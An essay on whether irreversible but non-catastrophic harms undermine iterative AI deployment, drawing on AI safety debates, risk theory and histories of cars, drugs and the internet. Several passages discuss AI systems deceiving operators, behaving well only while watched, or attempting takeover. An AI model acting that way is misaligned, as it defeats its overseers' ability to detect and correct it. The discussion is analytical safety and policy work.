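# Do irreversible harms short of catastrophe defeat the case for iterative AI deployment?

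## The iterative deployment argument and what it assumes

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI systems and using experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI has defended it as a safety strategy since at least 2023. The argument is that AI systems, like other engineered systems, will go wrong in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and that learning from the failures of weak systems does less harm than learning from the failures of strong ones. The strategy assumes that early failures are bounded, meaning that people survive the damage and can act on what they learn.

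Some bounded failures, though, cause irreparable damage that still falls far short of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means extinction, permanent loss of human control, or damage from which civilisation may not recover. Whether these smaller irreversible harms defeat the case for releasing AI in steps depends on what that case assumes.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI proposed deploying less powerful versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and learning from them. It defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice, and most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Learning from weaker versions would leave as few situations as possible with only "one shot to get it right". A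 gradual transition would also give policymakers and institutions time to adapt the economy and write regulation, and let people work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI acknowledged that deployment might empower malicious actors, disrupt society or accelerate an unsafe race, and said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

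Two years later, the company based the strategy on a theory of how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, contrasts two views. On the discontinuous view, AI systems solve toy problems until a sudden moment when they can change the world. Developers can only practice for that moment, by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way, a language model whose full release it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. On the continuous view, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now takes the continuous view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

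The company called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for the field. People who expected a sudden jump saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, disputed OpenAI's account of this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is iterative deployment, and that none of this caution came from a belief in sudden jumps. If GPT-2 was an early case of the strategy, then holding a model back until its effects are clearer is part of iterative deployment. On OpenAI's account, holding a model back looks more like the practice that iterative deployment replaced. Brundage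 feared that this account put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He also broadened the strategy to include what he called resilience. He argued that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, and that no single laboratory can ensure this goes well. If models make it easier to create a new pathogen, for example, society will need countermeasures that work whatever the pathogen is. Altman did not present deployment as the company's only safety strategy, and he expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems together before going further.

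### Four premises, one of them usually missing

OpenAI has never laid the argument out step by step in these statements. A fair reconstruction needs four premises:

1. Early systems can do only limited damage.
2. People notice the failures of early systems.
3. The lessons of those failures carry over to stronger systems.
4. The failures leave society no worse placed to use those lessons.

If all four hold, releasing systems in steps leaves people better prepared for the stronger ones.

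The limit on damage is fairly secure for weak systems, but it won't last, because the strategy aims to arrive safely at systems that could do enormous damage. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable relative to their benefits, and said it might then test them in secure settings or release only tools the models had developed. Noticing failures also requires monitoring, and the company relies on assessments before and after deployment. Users will report an insulting chatbot within hours, but they are much less likely to catch a system that behaves well only while its operators are watching.

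The continuous picture of progress mainly supports the claim that lessons carry over. If each system differs only a little from the last, then the last is a good guide to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in Nolan's report that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from anything it had deployed before. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. How well this premise holds therefore depends on how much each system differs from the last.

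The fourth premise, that failures don't reduce society's ability to use their lessons, is the one in dispute, and it usually goes unstated. Knowledge of a danger helps only people who can still act on it. They may need to withdraw a system, delay the next one or pass a law, and the failure that revealed the danger can also leave them unable to do so. When Altman promises that OpenAI will "learn quickly and course-correct", he assumes that correction will remain possible. The company came closest to acknowledging this point in 2023, with its reservation about malicious actors and an unsafe race. A deployment could contribute to either and so leave whoever has to act next in a worse position. But OpenAI listed them as downsides to weigh against the upsides, and did not connect them with its ability to use what it learns.

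Believing that AI progress is continuous does not settle whether ChatGPT's release left people better placed. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that making models available is helpful on net at present, given proper precautions, but denied that ChatGPT's main effects had much to do with whether progress is continuous. In his account, the release set off a rush of spending on language models and interest in them, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. He left open whether these effects were good or bad overall. Someone could therefore fully accept the continuous view, agree that ChatGPT taught its developers a great deal, and still ask whether the release left them less time to use what they learned.

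### The single-shot objection

The best-known argument against learning by iteration disputes the claim that lessons carry over from weaker systems to dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that developers must align a dangerously intelligent system (get it to pursue the goals they intend) on the first critical try. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. If a system kills everyone, nobody is left to build a corrected version. Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that they must then apply it under conditions in which they could never safely test it. Some problems, such as deliberate deception of the operators, may not show up in weak systems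 at all, and others may return after a first patch has suppressed them. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, still holds that any theory of how to survive such a system has to come from experiments that people survive.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) replied that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to study, and standards for interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model) that they could not yet meet but could work towards. Christiano concluded that the critical try does not make the scientific problem so much harder,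 but makes the institutional problem vastly harder because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, and nothing will force them to solve it until too late.

Yudkowsky concedes that people can learn something from weak systems, and Christiano concedes that the last step allows no retry, so they disagree about whether people can learn *enough* beforehand. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) notes that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. People also get some hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. Carlsmith adds that developers can learn from failures short of extinction, since they might catch AI systems attempting to take over. It remains an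 open question whether the lower-stakes settings resemble the high-stakes one closely enough.

This exchange treats failures before the critical try only as evidence, whether plentiful or scarce, and leaves out their effects on the people who will later have to make that try. Those people could reach it well informed but short of time, or facing more reckless rivals than they would otherwise have had. A defender of iterative deployment who shows that lessons carry over to the critical try must still address these effects.

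### Harms that nobody can undo

A harm is irreversible when nobody can realistically undo it within the time that matters. Some irreversible harms are self-contained, which means they leave the chance of a later catastrophe roughly unchanged. Breaking an heirloom vase, for example, doesn't make a house fire more likely. Other irreversible harms are risk-raising, which means they fall short of catastrophe themselves but make a later one more likely, or later correction harder. When overuse of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria, patients may well recover from this winter's infections, but doctors have lost a drug they would have needed against a worse one.

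The distinction has a simple form in terms of probability. Write $C$ for a later catastrophe and $H$ for the harm. If the harm is self-contained, then

$$P(C \mid H) \approx P(C \mid \text{no } H),$$

and if it is risk-raising, the left-hand side is clearly larger. The comparison has to be causal, with everything else about the world held fixed. A careless society will suffer more accidents of every kind, and it does not follow that the small ones bring on the large ones.

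The severity of a harm does not determine whether it makes catastrophe more likely. A death is irreversible and as grave as a harm to one person can be, but it may not affect the chance of catastrophe. The theft of a dangerous model might raise that chance considerably, even if it injures nobody at the time. Only harms that raise the risk of catastrophe contradict the premise that failures leave society no worse placed to avoid one. Other harms still count against a release, as any drawback does.

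Carlsmith's analysis includes one way a lesser harm could lead to a greater one. He ties the critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. That ability depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. A war or another breakdown of social order could make attempts to seize power more likely to succeed, and so more attractive to many AI systems at once. An early failure that weakens society can therefore bring the critical try closer, because a less capable system could then have a decisive strategic advantage.

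Harms can be more or less irreversible, depending on how hard they are to undo and how long that takes. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, one participant gave global warming as an in-between case, since people might reverse it with geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), but doing so would be far from trivial and the planet has no saved copy to restore. Time can matter as much as difficulty. Suppose hackers use an AI system to compromise the equipment behind a country's power grid, and engineers need ten years to replace it. The country can undo the harm in time if AI systems able to cause a catastrophe are thirty years away, but not if they are five years away. In the second case, the harm is permanent for the purposes of this argument. Faster AI progress therefore makes more harms irreversible in this sense.

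### What it would take to defeat the argument

Someone who claims that irreversible harms defeat the case for iterative deployment may mean only that the argument is invalid as stated, meaning that its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. One coherent example is enough to show this. Suppose an early failure does limited damage, everybody notices it, and it teaches a lesson about stronger systems, but it also permanently gives some people a dangerous capability. The three premises that defenders usually state are all true in this case, yet people may still end up worse prepared. This is a real flaw, but defenders can easily fix it by adding the missing premise and arguing that it usually holds.

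A far stronger claim is that deployment makes people less safe on balance. An example cannot establish that; it takes magnitudes. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a later catastrophe is 10 per cent if a developer holds its system back. The lessons of a release would cut this to 8 per cent, but the release also has a one-in-four chance of causing a harm that adds 12 percentage points. The overall chance is then

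$$8 + 0.25 \times 12 = 11 \text{ per cent},$$

and the release has made matters worse. If the harm has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the total is 9.2 per cent, and the release pays even though exactly the same harm is possible. What counts on both sides is the counterfactual effect, the difference a release makes compared with what would have happened without it. A harm that a rival's model would have caused a month later adds little to the case against release. By the same token, a lesson that researchers would have learned in the laboratory while they waited adds little to the case for it.

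The claim may also be that the argument needs an added condition: releasing in steps is safe provided the failures it risks leave people able to respond. OpenAI already accepts related conditions. It has said that it may limit some systems to trusted users, and that anyone thinking of sharing a model's weights (the trained parameters, which outsiders can then copy and modify) should consider how a malicious party could alter the model. Mowshowitz separates open from closed iterative deployment on similar grounds, and thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind because the developer has better options when something goes wrong. A company that adopted such a condition might change little about how it launches a chatbot it can switch off, but it would have to think much harder before publishing weights, which it can never recall.

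## The view that permanent harms are ordinary costs

Some defenders of iterative deployment accept that it will cause permanent harms, but deny that this sets AI apart from other technologies. Cars, medicines and electricity have all killed people, and railways and factories permanently changed towns and trades. A rule against any technology that might do permanent harm would have prohibited all of these, and the lives they saved would have been lost. On this view, a permanent harm is a cost, sometimes a terrible one, and a technology should be judged by whether its benefits exceed its costs.

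The costs must include those of delay, which are often permanent too. Suppose that a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and that a regulator is considering two more years of tests. Waiting costs 20,000 lives. If the tests would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 50,000 people from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, they save

$$(0.05 - 0.01) \times 50{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

lives on average, and the regulator should approve the drug now. The patients who die in the meantime are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can bring them back either.

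The test gives a very different result for a catastrophe. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the same wait is justified if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in 400,000. So anyone who treats permanent harms as ordinary costs also has to hold that societies recover from them. The best evidence that they do comes from earlier technologies.

### Cars

The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate. By 1997 the rate had fallen to 1.7, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 CDC review. The latest full-year estimate is 1.10 for 2025, with 36,640 deaths, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of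 Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier. At the 1925 rate of 18, the driving Americans did in 1997 would have killed about 440,000 people instead of about 42,000.

Much of the later improvement came from studying crashes. In 1966 Congress let the federal government set safety standards for vehicles and roads. William Haddon, the physician who first ran the new road safety agency, had his staff look for ways to protect people before, during and after a crash by changing the driver, the vehicle or the road. Manufacturers fitted head rests, shatter-resistant windscreens and energy-absorbing steering wheels, while road builders added guardrails and poles that break away on impact. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated that such vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat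 belts account for more than 330,000 of these, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. NHTSA also credits better roads, drunk-driving laws and medical advances, according to Safety+Health's *Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*.

All this took many decades. Researchers were publishing on drinking and driving by 1904. As late as 1981, only about 11 per cent of Americans wore seat belts, and the first state law requiring drivers to wear them came in 1984. Well over three million Americans have died on the roads since the car arrived, many of them in ways that people already knew how to prevent.

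Richter, Barach and colleagues, in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes*, call this record a failure. They note that most of the fall in deaths per mile came before 1966, so the federal programme cannot explain it, and that annual deaths did not drop between 1991 and 1998. PBS adds that deaths per head were almost the same in 1997 as in 1921. Each mile had become much safer, but Americans were driving many more of them. The early fall partly helps the defenders, since it suggests that a society can learn from experience without a central plan. But safety can also worsen, as it did during the pandemic, when deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, according to NHTSA.

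### Drugs

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug damages the embryo in early pregnancy. The company withdrew it in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had linked it to malformed limbs. By then it had injured an estimated 10,000 or more children around the world. Many died in infancy, and the rest have lived with their injuries ever since.

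Few of these children were American. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up the application since 1960 because she was not satisfied with the evidence that the drug was safe. Congress still responded to the disaster by passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies had been able to start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments required them to get the FDA's approval first and to show in controlled studies that the drug worked. The harm had taken about four years to discover, and Congress changed the law within a year of the discovery.

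Slower approval also harmed people. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. He blamed the law, although introductions fell in Britain too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approvals sped up. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. On those figures Congress was right to speed up approval, but it did so only 30 years after the amendments. In 1998 the FDA even approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it from pregnant women.

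This history supports the defenders on the harm done by delay, but Kelsey's part in it supports the other side. Americans avoided most of the drug's harm because their regulator waited while people elsewhere found out what it did. A cautious country can benefit from other countries' mistakes only if the product does not reach everyone at once. The economist Joshua Gans has since modelled the choice between learning by doing and learning by waiting.

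### The internet

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It infected some machines so many times that they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then on the internet. The worm destroyed no files, and programmers worked out how to stop it within days. Almost nothing was permanently lost except some working time and people's habit of trusting other machines on the network.

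Institutions adapted almost as quickly. Within weeks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks. Governments, universities and companies set up similar teams, and in 1990 some of them founded an international forum to share information.

Engineers took much longer to deal with the flaw itself. The worm got in partly through a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than it has set aside memory for, and the excess overwrites the program's own instructions. In January 2003, over 14 years later, the Slammer worm exploited the same kind of flaw in Microsoft's database software and reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many administrators had not installed it. No response team can coordinate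 anything in ten minutes, so the institution built after 1988 was of little help during the worst of the spread.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a general theory on cases of this sort. He contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger, and Reason (2007) quotes his definitions. Under *anticipation*, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. *Resilience* is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, "learning to bounce back". Banning a medical drug is anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

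Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, sets out the three principles behind Wildavsky's preference for resilience:

- **Uncertainty:** nobody can be sure in advance what a new technology will do.
- **Connectedness:** the same things bring both safety and harm, so a ban on a harm also removes whatever safety came with it.
- **Sacrifice:** a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks, in the way that an economy adapts because some firms fail.

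Wildavsky concluded that the test for a technology should be "net benefit" and not "no harm". He opposed what he called trial without error, the demand that people solve a technology's problems before they introduce it. He thought this demand could never be met and would keep people from discovering the benefits. Trial and error accepts small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not change his mind. In a letter that year, *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that accidents show that risk is part of life.

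In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argue that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience instead needs resources that are useful against almost any danger, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and capable organisations, so economic growth is itself a safety measure. They cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces the risks of a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. That comparison assumes that higher income causes better health, but healthier people may also earn more.

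Wildavsky made an exception for dangers that people can predict well and know how to address, where he preferred anticipation to trial and error. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had described another exception, in which institutions are so distrusted or conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. If a danger is both unrecoverable and hard to predict, only the second exception gives a reason to abandon trial and error, and it is a very strong one. Many people who worry about advanced AI think it poses this sort of danger.

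Short accepted much of Wildavsky's theory but thought its general preference for resilience rested on questionable and possibly dangerous assumptions. Wildavsky had argued that because society keeps getting safer as new hazards arrive, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that some of this safety came from governments monitoring public health, which is anticipation. He also objected that a sum of benefits and harms ignores who receives each. For example, thalidomide injured children, while other patients gained from a freer drug market.

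The principle of sacrifice also requires that backup parts fail independently, and Short noted that they often do not in large, tightly connected systems. This is a serious difficulty for AI because a single model can serve millions of people and thousands of companies, so a flaw in it appears everywhere at once.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar outlook to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. They list many harms, including mass job losses in some occupations, rising inequality, surveillance, democratic backsliding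 and concentrated power. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are "still extremely serious", and argue that the harms deserve more attention than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people learn to make AI safe largely by using it. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tests far too easy. Developers of self-driving cars moved more slowly and had more success. Over two decades, they let the cars drive in gradually harder conditions and used the data from each stage to improve them. Waymo, which was cautious, now leads on safety, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its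 licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the safety records helped cause these commercial results.

They expect the same filter to catch misaligned AI systems, because a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. A system that deliberately behaves well until it has more power could pass this filter, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. A society can learn from its failures only if it can tell what caused them, and their own discussion of social media gives a reason to doubt that it always can. Car crashes are obvious, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people, and regulators have been slow to act.

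For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They group the measures into four kinds:

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press and fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government |
| Preparing specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
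| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Competition, open model releases, several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three kinds will help however AI develops. The last might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and stay ready to change course. That readiness is hard to reconcile with open releases, which nobody can recall. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI, and expect regulators in each industry to deal with races.

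Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation that justified a two-year delay for a one-in-400,000 reduction in risk. Insurers can price car accidents from millions of past cases, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they regard estimates of its probability as little more than personal judgement. This is a fair objection to stopping a technology by multiplying a tiny, invented probability by eight billion people. But it also weakens the cost-benefit test, because nobody can show that a release's benefits exceed its costs without some estimate of the largest cost. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

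Their later writing claims less. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, says that the core of the thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any particular impact, and they call this "a very weak claim". Late that year they wrote a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. The two groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The narrower thesis is easier to defend but gives less support to iterative deployment, because the reassurance came from the original forecast that change would be slow. Someone can accept that AI affects the world through products and adoption and still think that some of its harms will be irreversible.

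### Where the analogy is weakest

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. Derek Thompson, writing about the same debate, illustrates the worry by saying that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or viruses.

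A more specific limitation of the histories is that their harms were mostly self-contained. A fatal crash does not make the next car more dangerous or stop Congress from passing a safety law. Thalidomide and the Morris worm even made later correction easier, because they led to stronger regulators and the first response teams. These cases therefore show that societies recover when a failure leaves them able to act, but whether it will do so is in dispute, and the cases do not show what happens when a failure takes that ability away. The crash figures also leave out the car's contribution to climate change, a harm that accumulates and that nobody has yet corrected.

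Defenders can answer that most of the harm from AI products so far has been self-contained, such as bad advice or an unfair loan decision, and that anyone who thinks a particular harm raises the risk of catastrophe should explain how and by how much. They can add that releases produce the general resources Wildavsky relied on. Google, for example, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do. A release might therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe on balance, but the histories of cars and drugs cannot provide the numbers needed to show this.

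Slow learning is a separate problem. The Highway Safety Act came 43 years after the first figures on deaths per mile, and the first seat-belt law 61 years after them. Cars changed slowly enough for the old lessons to remain useful. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a lesson that takes even five years to learn may concern a system nobody uses any more. Defenders reply that the delays owed more to politics than to lack of knowledge, and that the drug amendments and the first response team show how quickly people can act after a shock. That is true, but a society that knows how to prevent a harm and waits decades to do so has still failed to correct it.

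Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer. They argue that safety concerns and regulation already slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm, which leaves time to learn. As of 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in highly consequential tasks. They acknowledge that regulators could intervene too late if adoption sped up, and they call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch. Slow adoption also gives less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise their work.

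The last weakness is in the evidence itself. People can study only those technologies whose users survived. Had an earlier invention killed everyone, there would be no historians to record it, so an unbroken record of survival is what any historian would find whether such inventions were rare or common. Even without this bias, the record is short. Suppose that there have been 20 technologies as far-reaching as the car or electricity and that none led to catastrophe. If each had carried a 14 per cent chance of one, the probability of getting through all 20 would have been

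$$(1 - 0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05,$$

which is low but not absurd. The record rules out very dangerous odds, and says little about whether the risk per technology was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

Defenders can fairly respond that survivorship bias removes some of the comfort people take from history but gives no positive reason to think AI dangerous. The bias also applies to caution, because nobody has records of a civilisation that died out because it delayed a technology it needed. It affects only harms that leave no survivors, so historians can still study wars, famines and collapsed states, and ask whether smaller disasters helped cause them.

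## The view that some permanent harms raise later catastrophic risk

Critics of iterative deployment can argue that a series of small harms, each of which raises the risk of catastrophe, leads to a failure that people can't survive. They don't have to claim that early AI systems will do enormous damage.

### How a series of survivable failures can end

The argument has five steps:

1. People benefit from a failure only if they get another attempt and can use what they learned in it.
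2. How much the lesson helps depends on the terms of that attempt, such as how much time people have, which safeguards still work and how many others are working against them.
3. Some failures do little damage but permanently worsen those terms.
4. Such losses add up, even when each one is small.
5. A series of failures that people survive one by one can therefore leave them in a position where an ordinary mistake is fatal.

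Suppose that three independent safeguards stand between an operator's error and a catastrophe, and that each misses one error in ten. An error then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past all three. If an accident permanently destroys one safeguard, the chance rises to one in a hundred, and a second such accident raises it to one in ten. Neither accident need hurt anyone. Suppose also that the operators learn well, and make half as many errors after each accident as before it. Compared with where they started, their risk has changed by a factor of

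$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.001} = 25.$$

They make a quarter as many errors and are in 25 times as much danger.

A developer that asked before each release only whether people would survive its failure would have correctly judged that they would, and would have approved both of the releases that led to these accidents. It would not have considered what the survivors would have to work with afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks that iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. But a bad release can make stopping harder. He points out that releasing models the moment they are ready sets a precedent, which affects other companies' decisions as well as the developer's own.

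### The Viking lander

Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability begins with Viking 1, a Mars lander that engineers lost while trying to prolong its life. It landed in July 1976. Nobody could go there to fix it, but it could accept new instructions by radio. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, recorded how contact ended. By 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Experts recommended discharging them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time, and on 19 November a ground station sent the commands for this. (NASA gives 11 November as the lander's last day.) The new charging instructions overwrote the antenna-pointing settings in the computer's memory. The antenna no longer pointed at Earth, so the engineers lost the radio link they needed to correct the mistake.

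The engineers soon worked out what had happened, calculated where the antenna was probably pointing, and spent four months trying to get a signal through. Ten months earlier, they had prepared for a loss of contact by installing a program that would make the lander transmit on its own after about two months without a command. According to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned to listen for that transmission on 5 May 1983. But the backup relied on the same antenna, and nobody ever regained contact.

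Yudkowsky concludes that engineers who can send repairs to a space probe still can't fix it as a mechanic can fix a car by walking over to it. Their repairs only help with errors that leave the repair channel working. If the error is in the channel itself, the engineers are no better off than they would be without one. Iterative deployment also relies on repair channels, such as monitoring and the power to withdraw a product, and a harm that raises later risk can damage them.

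Yudkowsky writes that the antenna had been pointing at the Viking orbiter, but according to Mudgway's report, controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980 and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. The lander had also lost one of its two receivers. This did the mission little harm at the time, but the remaining receiver could pick up signals only through the main antenna, so contact in both directions now depended on a single pointing program. With the other receiver, engineers might have had a second way to reach the lander, so its loss may have made a later mistake irreversible. That loss is much closer to a harm that raises later risk than the overwritten memory, which ended the mission.

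Yudkowsky's other main point is that a project can be unrepeatable even though its parts are repeatable. A shoe company can design a bad shoe and then a better one, but its founders usually get only one chance at the company. French soldiers could lose one clash with the German army in 1940 and win another, but once France fell, its generals could not go back to 1929, when they started building the Maginot Line, and extend the fortifications. So the fact that developers can fix a chatbot after a bad launch doesn't show that the development of advanced AI as a whole allows second chances. But some companies succeed, so we can infer little about a project's odds of success from its unrepeatability alone.

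Much of the essay concerns only superintelligence. Besides his older point that nobody can safely test a lethal system, Yudkowsky argues that a weaker system may behave well because it knows it could not win, and that several superintelligent systems would bargain with one another instead of protecting humans. These claims are about hostile agents, or about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, so they don't apply to a stolen model or a damaged institution. Someone could reject all of them and still accept the lesson of the antenna. But the essay offers no evidence that today's AI products damage the means of correction, so critics who want to apply its argument to smaller harms need evidence from elsewhere.

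### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed a way of thinking about such harms from public health. Researchers can sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they can also ask how many deaths would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, but it raises the chance of several. Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe in a similar way. If $X$ is such a catastrophe and $f$ is the factor, then its contribution is

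$$P(X \mid f \text{ at its present level}) - P(X \mid f \text{ at its minimum}).$$

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that as much as a tenth of that risk might disappear without the prospect of such a war. The prospect of war would then contribute up to 1.7 percentage points, over a hundred times his estimate for all natural risks combined, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. A great-power war could matter this much without killing everyone, because states at war may build weapons they would not otherwise build and stop cooperating on other dangers.

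Ord's measure lets critics of iterative deployment compare a leaked model with a war or a pandemic by how many percentage points each adds to the risk of catastrophe, without predicting exactly how each would lead to one. But his numbers are his own judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor would give them little weight. The measure also concerns the removal of a whole factor, whereas a developer needs to know how much one more release would change that factor.

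Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's idea of a risk factor to existing AI systems. They proposed that some documented effects of AI make other existential risks more likely, and traced possible causal routes through the balance of power and the security of information. None of these routes requires AGI. They presented this as a hypothesis, and the plausibility of a route does not establish how much it raises the risk.

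### Harms that accumulate

Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* hypothesis from an *accumulative* one. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

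Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers routinely get into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust authority riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, whereas a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout.

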